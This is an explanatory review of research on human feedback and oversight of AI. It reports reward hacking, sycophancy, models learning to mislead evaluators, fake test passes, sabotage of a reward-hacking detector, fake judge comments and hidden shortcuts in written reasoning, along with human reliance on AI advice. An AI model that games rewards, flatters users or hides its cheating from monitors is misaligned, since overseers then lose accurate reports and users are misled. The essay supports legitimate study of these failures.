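Researchers usually know where a planted shortcut is in the image, and they can make test images without it. They may be unable to locate or remove a real one. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A scanner probably leaves traces across the whole image, so a doctor would have no region to mark.

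Without clean test images, it is hard to tell how serious a fault is. When Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, the original network scored 50%, and the correction raised that by 32 points. When they used the average colour of the background instead, the original network scored 81%, and the correction raised that by only six points, to 87%.

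The asthma rule would be harder still to correct, because refitting needs cases in which the shortcut fails. The bird experiment had 240 training images in which the background did not match the bird, and the researchers could have made more by pasting birds onto other backgrounds. The pneumonia records may have held few such cases, and a hospital can't create more. These experiments show that feedback can remove a shortcut when other features are enough to give the right answer, but not how many real shortcuts meet that condition.

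### When the feedback itself is unstable

Most of these experiments also assumed that people's feedback was correct and consistent. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when professionals gave feedback during their daily work. Their system was a tool for simplifying 3D computer models, not a classifier. It removed polygons, the small flat faces that make up a model's surface, while trying to preserve the model's appearance. In each round, an artist rated four versions from 1 to 5, or 0 for a faulty one. The software turned these ratings into comparisons and used them to adjust nine settings for the next round.

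Two artists used the system for three months. In 415 of 549 attempts, they stopped after the first round without using the feedback loop. In the other 134, they reached a satisfactory result only 16 times, or 12%. Success was more common in a laboratory study with 20 people and simpler models, at 97 of 200 attempts. But ratings rarely improved from round to round, with a clear upward trend in only four of the 79 laboratory attempts that lasted at least four rounds.

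The ratings were sometimes contradictory. One artist gave two identical versions of a head a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He said his ratings depended on what he had seen before, that he tended to give one version in each round a terrible rating, and that he sometimes changed his goal partway through. The other artist gave a wheel the top rating because it looked good from the front, and he missed the damage at the back. He also found it frustrating to see flawed versions after a partly good one. The system's output was therefore changing the judgements it was supposed to learn from.

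Ou and colleagues think human error probably started the failures, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. The software may also have had too few ratings to succeed, even if the artists had been perfectly consistent. The attempts in the field that went beyond one round lasted about four rounds on average, which gives roughly 16 ratings for nine settings.

Giving feedback can also change what people think of a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who corrected an object detector's mistakes in more detail viewed it more negatively. In earlier studies, giving feedback increased trust, but people were mostly adjusting a system to their own taste.

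## Experiments in training language models on human judgement

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast collection of documents, so the model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Its fault, among the six, is the wrong target. RLHF changes the target to the answer a person would prefer. This works well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one; otherwise the new target is wrong too.

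### The RLHF procedure

*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the standard procedure to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2022. It has three stages:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula.
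3. The main model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third stage the reward model stands in for the raters, and it scores far more answers than they could read. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of the first stage:

score = reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

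Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made an answer with a reward of 3 eight times as likely as before. Its score after the penalty is 3 − 0.5 × ln 8 ≈ 1.96. An answer with a reward of 2.5 and an unchanged probability scores 2.5, so training now favours that one. The penalty discourages strange text that earns a high reward, but it also limits how much feedback can change the model.

Raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the raters' judgement, feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

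It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the third stage. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation works nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to it being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models were. A commenter disagreed because RLHF was about the only difference he could see between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

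### Corrections within a conversation

Users also correct a chatbot while talking to it, which changes its next answer but not the model itself. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can gain from very good corrections within one conversation.

A model attempted a problem. If its answer was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. The best feedback came from a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. This second model explained the mistake without revealing the answer. For each task, the researchers also calculated a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback.

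Models improved much more when the feedback included an explanation than when they were told only that their answer was wrong. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 96.5% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, which was 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points more than without them. But no model reached its ceiling on any of the nine tasks. Even the best models finished 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

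Poor feedback explains only part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and two people checked samples of the classifications. In 63% to 100% of the errors, depending on the task, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out.

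Making the model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the ceiling. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer, nor its familiarity with the topic, nor the number of steps in the problem predicted which errors would persist. Different models got stuck on different questions.

One of the tasks suggests where feedback of this kind runs out. Both Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. When the researchers changed the rules of arithmetic to those of base 16, no model got more than 20% right. Explanations could steer a skill that the models already had, but they did much less to establish an unfamiliar rule. (The feedback was also worse on this task, because GPT-4.1 mini found it difficult too.)

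The sizes of these gaps are probably out of date because the models are from early 2025. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 15–25% is roughly five to seven of them. An AI wrote all the feedback, whereas a person would often explain the error less well but might notice the model repeating itself and try something else.

### Giving in to a wrong objection

Models can also be too easy to correct. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, for example by dropping a right answer because the user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of this behaviour in 13 saved versions of models from five families. They found it in every version that had gone through further training, but it was largely absent from those that had only learned to predict text.

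When the objection named a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A sensible listener would need more persuading to abandon a well-founded answer. Further training includes imitation as well as preference comparisons, so the result does not show that the comparisons alone are responsible. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

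A difference between the experiments may explain why models ignore good corrections and accept bad ones. Jiang and colleagues withheld the answer, so the model had to work it out, whereas a user who suggests an alternative gives the model an answer that is easy to adopt whether or not it is right.

Human raters seem to be partly responsible for sycophancy in language models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing human comparisons, they found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred, so a model can gain approval by agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting answers more strongly by the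 reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

Adding more raters would not remove a preference that they share. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies how errors pass from supervisors to the model they train. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, yet the trained model has an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, because it inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. The proofs cover only simple linear learners, but the same probably holds for language models. A language model can easily learn to agree with the user if raters favor agreement, but it can't learn their careless slips because these follow no pattern.

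*The Polite Liar* similarly argues that raters mark down answers that express uncertainty, so training favours confident ones. It does not measure this effect.

Sycophancy may also be several faults that look alike. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the model's words identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but all three could be separated perfectly using the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. Because raters see only the words, they could correct one kind without knowing that the others were still there.

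We know less about how sycophantic answers affect the people who read them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and finds that it does not evaluate how people perceive sycophancy. Yet enough users complained of flattery in 2025 for OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

### Wrong answers that look right

Raters who prefer agreement could in principle check the facts, but it is harder to help raters who check and still miss the error. RLHF can produce more errors of this kind. Wen and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by checking evaluators' verdicts against known right answers, for model outputs from before and after RLHF. The evaluators had a few minutes per item to judge answers to questions about long passages, and programs written to solve set problems.

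RLHF made the evaluators worse at judging the model's answers without making the model better at either task. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and evaluators approve 200 (40%) of the wrong answers. If that rate rises by 24 points to 64%, they approve 320. Overall approval rises by 12 points, which can look like progress even though the model still answers 500 questions wrongly.

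Evaluators wrote tests to check the model's programs. After RLHF, the model produced more programs that passed all of these tests but were still partly wrong. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Lang and colleagues imagine a software agent that similarly scores better by hiding its error messages.

Earlier experiments used brittle rewards that researchers had designed for a model to exploit. Wen and colleagues used ordinary RLHF, and the misleading answers emerged without anyone asking for them. They also warn that methods that detect intentional deception won't necessarily detect the unintended kind.

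### Safety training that worked only in chat

Feedback can also fix a fault in the setting where people give it but not elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a clear case in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For instance, a coding model might end a test run early so that the testing software records a pass.

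Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models, with rewards from automatic tests. The model learned to cheat. Once it cheated in more than 2% of attempts, its results worsened on six tests of broader misbehaviour. In a comparison run, a penalty discouraged cheating, and the model's results on those six tests did not worsen.

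The model also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. In 12% of attempts at one task, it sabotaged work on a tool for detecting reward hacking.

The team then applied RLHF safety training with the usual chat-like requests. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that it was fixed. This is an example of distribution shift. More ratings of conversations would have made the developer more confident in a fix that did not extend to agent work.

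Three remedies worked:

- Preventing the cheating in the first place, for example with a penalty.
- Widening the safety training to cover more varied situations than chat.
- Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting. It reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time.

The last remedy, allowing the shortcut in the instructions, makes sense if we think of training as evidence about which rule is right. Rewarding a shortcut that the instructions forbid strengthens rules like "ignore what people want". If the instructions allow the shortcut, taking it is consistent with "do what people ask", so training is less likely to strengthen the worse rule. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, so this remedy only limits how far the fault spreads.

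*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to repeat the work with openly available models, which got weaker results. The models learned to cheat across a range of training settings. They misbehaved severely on some tests, but not consistently or frequently across all of them. Cheating therefore seems easy to produce, but whether it spreads to other behaviour depends on details that nobody has fully identified.

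A repair may fail to carry over partly because the model expects a different level of supervision. The 2026 forum post *why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to cheat depends on its beliefs about whether anyone is checking, how capable the grader is and whether partial success earns points. Good behaviour under close supervision is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave without it.

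### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model does. In the open-model experiments, when training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in the RLHF formula, the model unexpectedly learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

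*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related effect that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty intended for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking one without mentioning it.

According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

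If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of how often it happened, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. On that assumption, the shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An engineer who tracked suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

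Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro when it came out, because the test did not exist yet. The better a model is at this, the less reassurance a reader can take from its written reasoning.

### Helping the judge

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five weaknesses of human supervision: biased judgement, disputed values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. They argue for strengthening people's judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more and harder work.

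A critic can help a human judge who has limited attention or expertise by pointing out a possible error. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that recognising a flaw somebody else has pointed out is easier than finding one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI as the judge. One model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether the final answer was right, and its verdicts were the only reward. In the debate version, the solver's model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The critic earned whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the right answers, but used them for training only in a third version, as a comparison:

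| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so the solver surpassed it in all three versions. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the known answers, a gain of only two points.

The bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

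The critic paid attention to skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge did not. But it was rewarded for winning, and it learned tricks of its own. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply partly offset the damage.

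In another experiment, the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge that saw a single solution, because the judge's choices between solutions depended on things other than correctness. RLHF usually collects human judgements as comparisons of this kind.

Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and co-authors had less success with a similar experiment in 2026. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false criticisms. Kenton and colleagues blame the easier problems and the tight limit that Wells and co-authors put on the model's reasoning. That may be right, but the main question remains open because the two experiments gave opposite results.

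Tests with human judges are older, and their results are also mixed. In 2022, Parrish and co-authors found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and co-authors found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. The most encouraging result came in 2024 from Khan and co-authors, whose human judges answered 88% of questions about a story correctly after a debate between AI systems, compared with 60% for people who had no help. However, the debaters could read the story and the judges could not, so much of the benefit may have come from information the debaters passed on, rather than from better judgement of the same material.

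Mathematics is a favorable case for a critic, because an error is still an error even when someone defends it. It is harder to settle whether a summary is fair or advice is kind by pointing to a line in the text, and a critic does not resolve disagreements about values.

### Rewards from tests and outcomes

For some tasks, developers can compare the model's answer with a known solution, or run its code to see whether it works, instead of using a rater. Flattery and an authoritative tone don't affect these checks. The checks also provide information about the answer without relying on a rater to notice it, which explains why known answers gave the best results in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

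Such a program also rewards right answers reached by faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) counted these as a model learned to answer questions about images. In one pass through the training data, they made up roughly 20,600 of about 230,000 responses, or 8.9%. That is about 15% of the right answers, assuming that every response the paper's stricter judge accepted had the right answer. A reward based on the answer alone would have reinforced the faulty reasoning too.

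The stricter judge in *ContextRL* was itself a model with extra information about the problem. Judging the reasoning as well as the answer therefore brings back an evaluator that can make mistakes, though a better-informed one.

Tests can fail more badly when the model can interfere with them. Anthropic's coding model, which was rewarded for passing tests, learned to fake a pass. Known answers had a less obvious drawback in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much larger than with an AI judge, for reasons the team does not yet understand. There is also no test for much of what people ask chatbots, including most advice.

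### Does RLHF hide problems?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that RLHF hides faults by its nature. His post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares RLHF to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also stop their programs from reporting others. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it.

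Engineers in most fields improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that. Wentworth calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "uniquely terrible" because it interferes with seeing what goes wrong. RLHF fixes some problems, but it also favours whatever faults people regularly overlook. This can happen without any intelligence or intent in the model, so it applies to weak models as well as strong ones.

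Wentworth answers the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time and we have survived. He agrees that large organisations are notorious for this, and adds that the problems often become public only after a disaster. He thinks we have survived because twentieth-century disasters could hardly have wiped out humanity.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano accepts that RLHF removes behaviour that looks bad and can leave behaviour that looks fine but isn't. But he argues that developers can still train models without it. They can also train a model on weak evaluators' ratings and have stronger evaluators check the results, which produces realistic examples of misled evaluators to study. He doubts that giving up RLHF would lead anyone to make deeper repairs, since people would first try other quick fixes, which exist for most of the same problems.

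The later experiments support Wentworth's prediction about what training does. Wen and colleagues' programs passed their evaluators' tests, Anthropic's model behaved well in chat, and the Gemini run produced fewer suspicious words, but the fault remained in each case. The experiments also support Christiano's point that researchers can study such faults. In each one, the researchers had evidence that did not depend on the ratings: known right answers, tests in another setting, or signs of cheating in the solutions.

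So the disagreement matters most for tasks where nobody has a second source of evidence. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator. The design works as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Stronger evaluators would help only if one of them thought to ask. Christiano does not claim to have solved this. He counts training AI systems to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the result among the work he most wants to see.

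The two sides also disagree about how much harm an overlooked fault would do. In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward should be catastrophic. The other replies that small errors are tolerable if ratings are roughly right everywhere, and that the danger is in situations where ratings are wildly wrong. The first participant accepts this, but points out that RLHF rewards a mixture of what looks good and what is good, and that some of the good should survive.

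Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method might show how much a fault spreads because raters overlook it and how much it would have spread anyway.

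## Experiments in which people review AI advice

In a typical experiment on AI advice, a participant sees a case and an AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer, which the researchers check against a known correct answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

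### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues included an experiment only if it reported how well the person did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. These papers measured success in different ways, including accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

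| Person and AI together, compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
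| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Complementarity, where a person and AI together do better than either alone, appeared on average only when the person was the stronger party. One experiment in the collection used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's accuracy alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

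For every 1,000 hotel reviews, then, people changed 40 more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 1,000 birds, they corrected 170 more answers than they made wrong, so they must have corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who does little better than guessing on hotel reviews has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

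The average gain in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results. But creation tasks did significantly better than decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because a person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each do the whole task, and the person then chooses between their answers. Dividing a decision into parts beforehand might work better, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

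The results behind these averages differ widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the overall figure is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. They also had to leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where working together might help most. Researchers chose tasks that were convenient to study, and these may not resemble the ones people bring to AI at work.

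The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one raised by chance. Suppose a person and an AI are both truly right 75% of the time, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher measured score will average about 76.7%, so a pair that is also truly right 75% of the time would appear to do 1.7 points worse. This bias matters only when the person and the AI are closely matched, so it can't explain the large losses where the AI was much stronger.

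### Learning when to trust the AI

Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same 74 studies and argue that participants had little chance to learn how to use the advice. The typical study had one session with no practice and never showed participants the right answers. The median number of cases was 30. Showing someone the right answer after each case is called outcome feedback. It informs the reviewer but doesn't change the model, unlike the feedback engineers use for training.

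Thirty cases give a participant little evidence about where an AI is weak. Suppose the AI is right on only 60% of one kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the total. A participant would meet about three such cases, and about one participant in five would see the AI get all three right. The others would see at least one mistake, but would recognize it only if someone told them the right answer.

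Ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in at least some of their conditions. Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without it, again measuring each pair against the better of the two alone:

| Results | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

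The numbers in brackets are 95% credible intervals, ranges that probably contain the true values. Both intervals for outcome feedback include zero, so these results do not establish that feedback produces complementarity. There is stronger evidence that feedback is associated with better results, at least in experiments where the AI explained its answers. The analysis puts the probability of this association at 97% in those experiments and 84% across all the experiments.

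This may be because people who see explanations followed by the right answers can learn which explanations to distrust. Without the answers, fluent explanations of wrong and correct diagnoses look much alike. Berger and colleagues favour a similar account, but only 24 of the 370 results come from experiments with both explanations and feedback.

None of the 74 studies assigned people at random to receive feedback or not. The ten with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other factors from the original analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They accept that only an experiment that varies feedback directly can show that it causes the improvement. In three studies with data on individual cases, people came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time only when they had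 informative signals about its accuracy.

Outside the laboratory, people often learn the right answer late or never, and the outcomes they do see can mislead them. For instance, a doctor who compared the model's predictions with the recorded deaths in the pneumonia data would have learned to trust it on asthmatic patients, whom it would have endangered.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers often plant errors in AI advice to see how people respond. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other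 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They could see the image in every case, so this result is consistent with automation bias.

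*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and co-authors, reports a similar trial with a chatbot. The trial tested whether physicians trained to use AI are still vulnerable to faulty advice when they can choose whether to use it. The physicians diagnosed patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which included errors for some physicians and were error-free for others. The physicians were still vulnerable, and those offered faulty recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free ones.

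These scores measure diagnostic reasoning, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, scored top-choice diagnoses separately, with 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a clinically reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one. An average over all cases also hides how low the scores were on cases with misleading recommendations. For example, if half of the recommendations were faulty and the other half helped as much as in the error-free group, the score on the faulty half would have been about 23 points lower.

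Zwaan and co-authors replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. The objection is strong because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice from the same source. The same mistakes in a textbook or from a senior colleague might have misled the physicians just as much. To test for a bias towards machines specifically, researchers would have to tell some participants that the same wrong advice came from a person.

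The gap also does not measure how much harm the AI did compared with having no AI, since the physicians with sound advice may have scored higher than they would have alone. For a hospital deciding whether review is a sufficient safeguard, however, why the errors got through matters less than the fact that the physicians often missed them.

A November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* varied the quality of the AI advice that 48 physicians received about heart sounds. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58% as the researchers degraded the AI. Together with the mammogram experiment, this suggests that the problem is not confined to chatbots or persuasive prose.

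Physicians can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access could have gained far more than two points by following it.

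A later trial of GPT-4, mentioned in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a modest improvement when physicians worked through patient-care tasks in stages. The models in these trials are now old, but reviewers still have to follow good advice and reject bad advice. A reviewer who becomes more or less trusting of AI in general gets better at one and worse at the other.

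### What planted errors can show

Planting errors in the AI's advice lets researchers test whether wrong advice causes doctors' mistakes, which is hard to do with hospital records. In ordinary use, an AI tends to be wrong on hard cases, which doctors would often get wrong without it. If both make the same mistake, researchers can't tell from the records whether the doctor followed the AI or misread the same shadow on the image. When researchers randomly choose who receives wrong advice, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference between them is good evidence that the advice caused it.

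How much accuracy falls overall depends on how many errors the researchers plant. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Suppose radiologists responded to each right or wrong suggestion just as they did there, but errors were rarer:

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Accuracy, little experience | Accuracy, extensive experience |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 71% |
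| 5% | 77% | 80% |
| 1% | 79% | 82% |

If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, the less experienced reviewers would still miss four in five of its mistakes, but this would barely lower the reviewers' average accuracy. The average would therefore hide how often review failed to catch the errors it was meant to catch.

People might respond differently to AI advice outside the laboratory. Bainbridge pointed out that people find it hard to keep watch for rare events, so reviewers may be less careful with an AI that is nearly always right. But participants in an experiment have less at stake than a doctor with a patient, and they often can't order another test or ask a colleague. Because short laboratory tasks leave out influences that could make review either better or worse, nobody can simply scale the results up or down.

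Errors planted by researchers may also be easier or harder to spot than most of a model's real mistakes. Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases, but in a live consultation the doctor is still asking questions when she receives the advice, so it can affect what she finds out as well as what she concludes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, checked for signs that doctors were copying an AI by comparing notes they wrote with and without a chatbot's help in preparing the consultation. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong, because notes based on good advice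 should look much like those a competent doctor would have written anyway.

### Analysts and an agent that takes sides

Experiments with planted errors need questions that have right answers, but much expert work also involves choosing between defensible options, where a reviewer has no error to find. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of how an AI agent affects such choices. Fifty analysts followed the agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of their analytical decisions.

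The trial came from Anthropic and used its own products, the coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The participants worked on data about a fictional farming cooperative, which offered its members a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of the members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it, and it required a gain in productivity of about 3–4%. Each analyst had to make four choices along the way:

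- *Measure.* Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield for each dollar of operating cost.
- *Method.* The analyst could compare how farms changed over time, or compare enrolled farms with others and adjust for their differences.
- *Scope.* The estimate could cover only the enrolled farms or the whole membership.
- *Weighting.* Every farm could count equally, or large producers could count for more.

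For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth coin flip set its preference on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about any of this, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none guessed it.

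About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent argued for it, compared with about 14% when the agent argued against it. The registered estimate of this effect was 72 percentage points. If the agent had no influence, analysts would have followed it half the time. Among analysts who had already taken a position, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed, so few were changing their minds anyway.

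In most cases the participant had no position to change. The agent gave its view first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974.

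The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. Its influence on the earlier choices mattered more. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, as 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) explains, and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Because it was exploratory, this result deserves less weight than the 86%.

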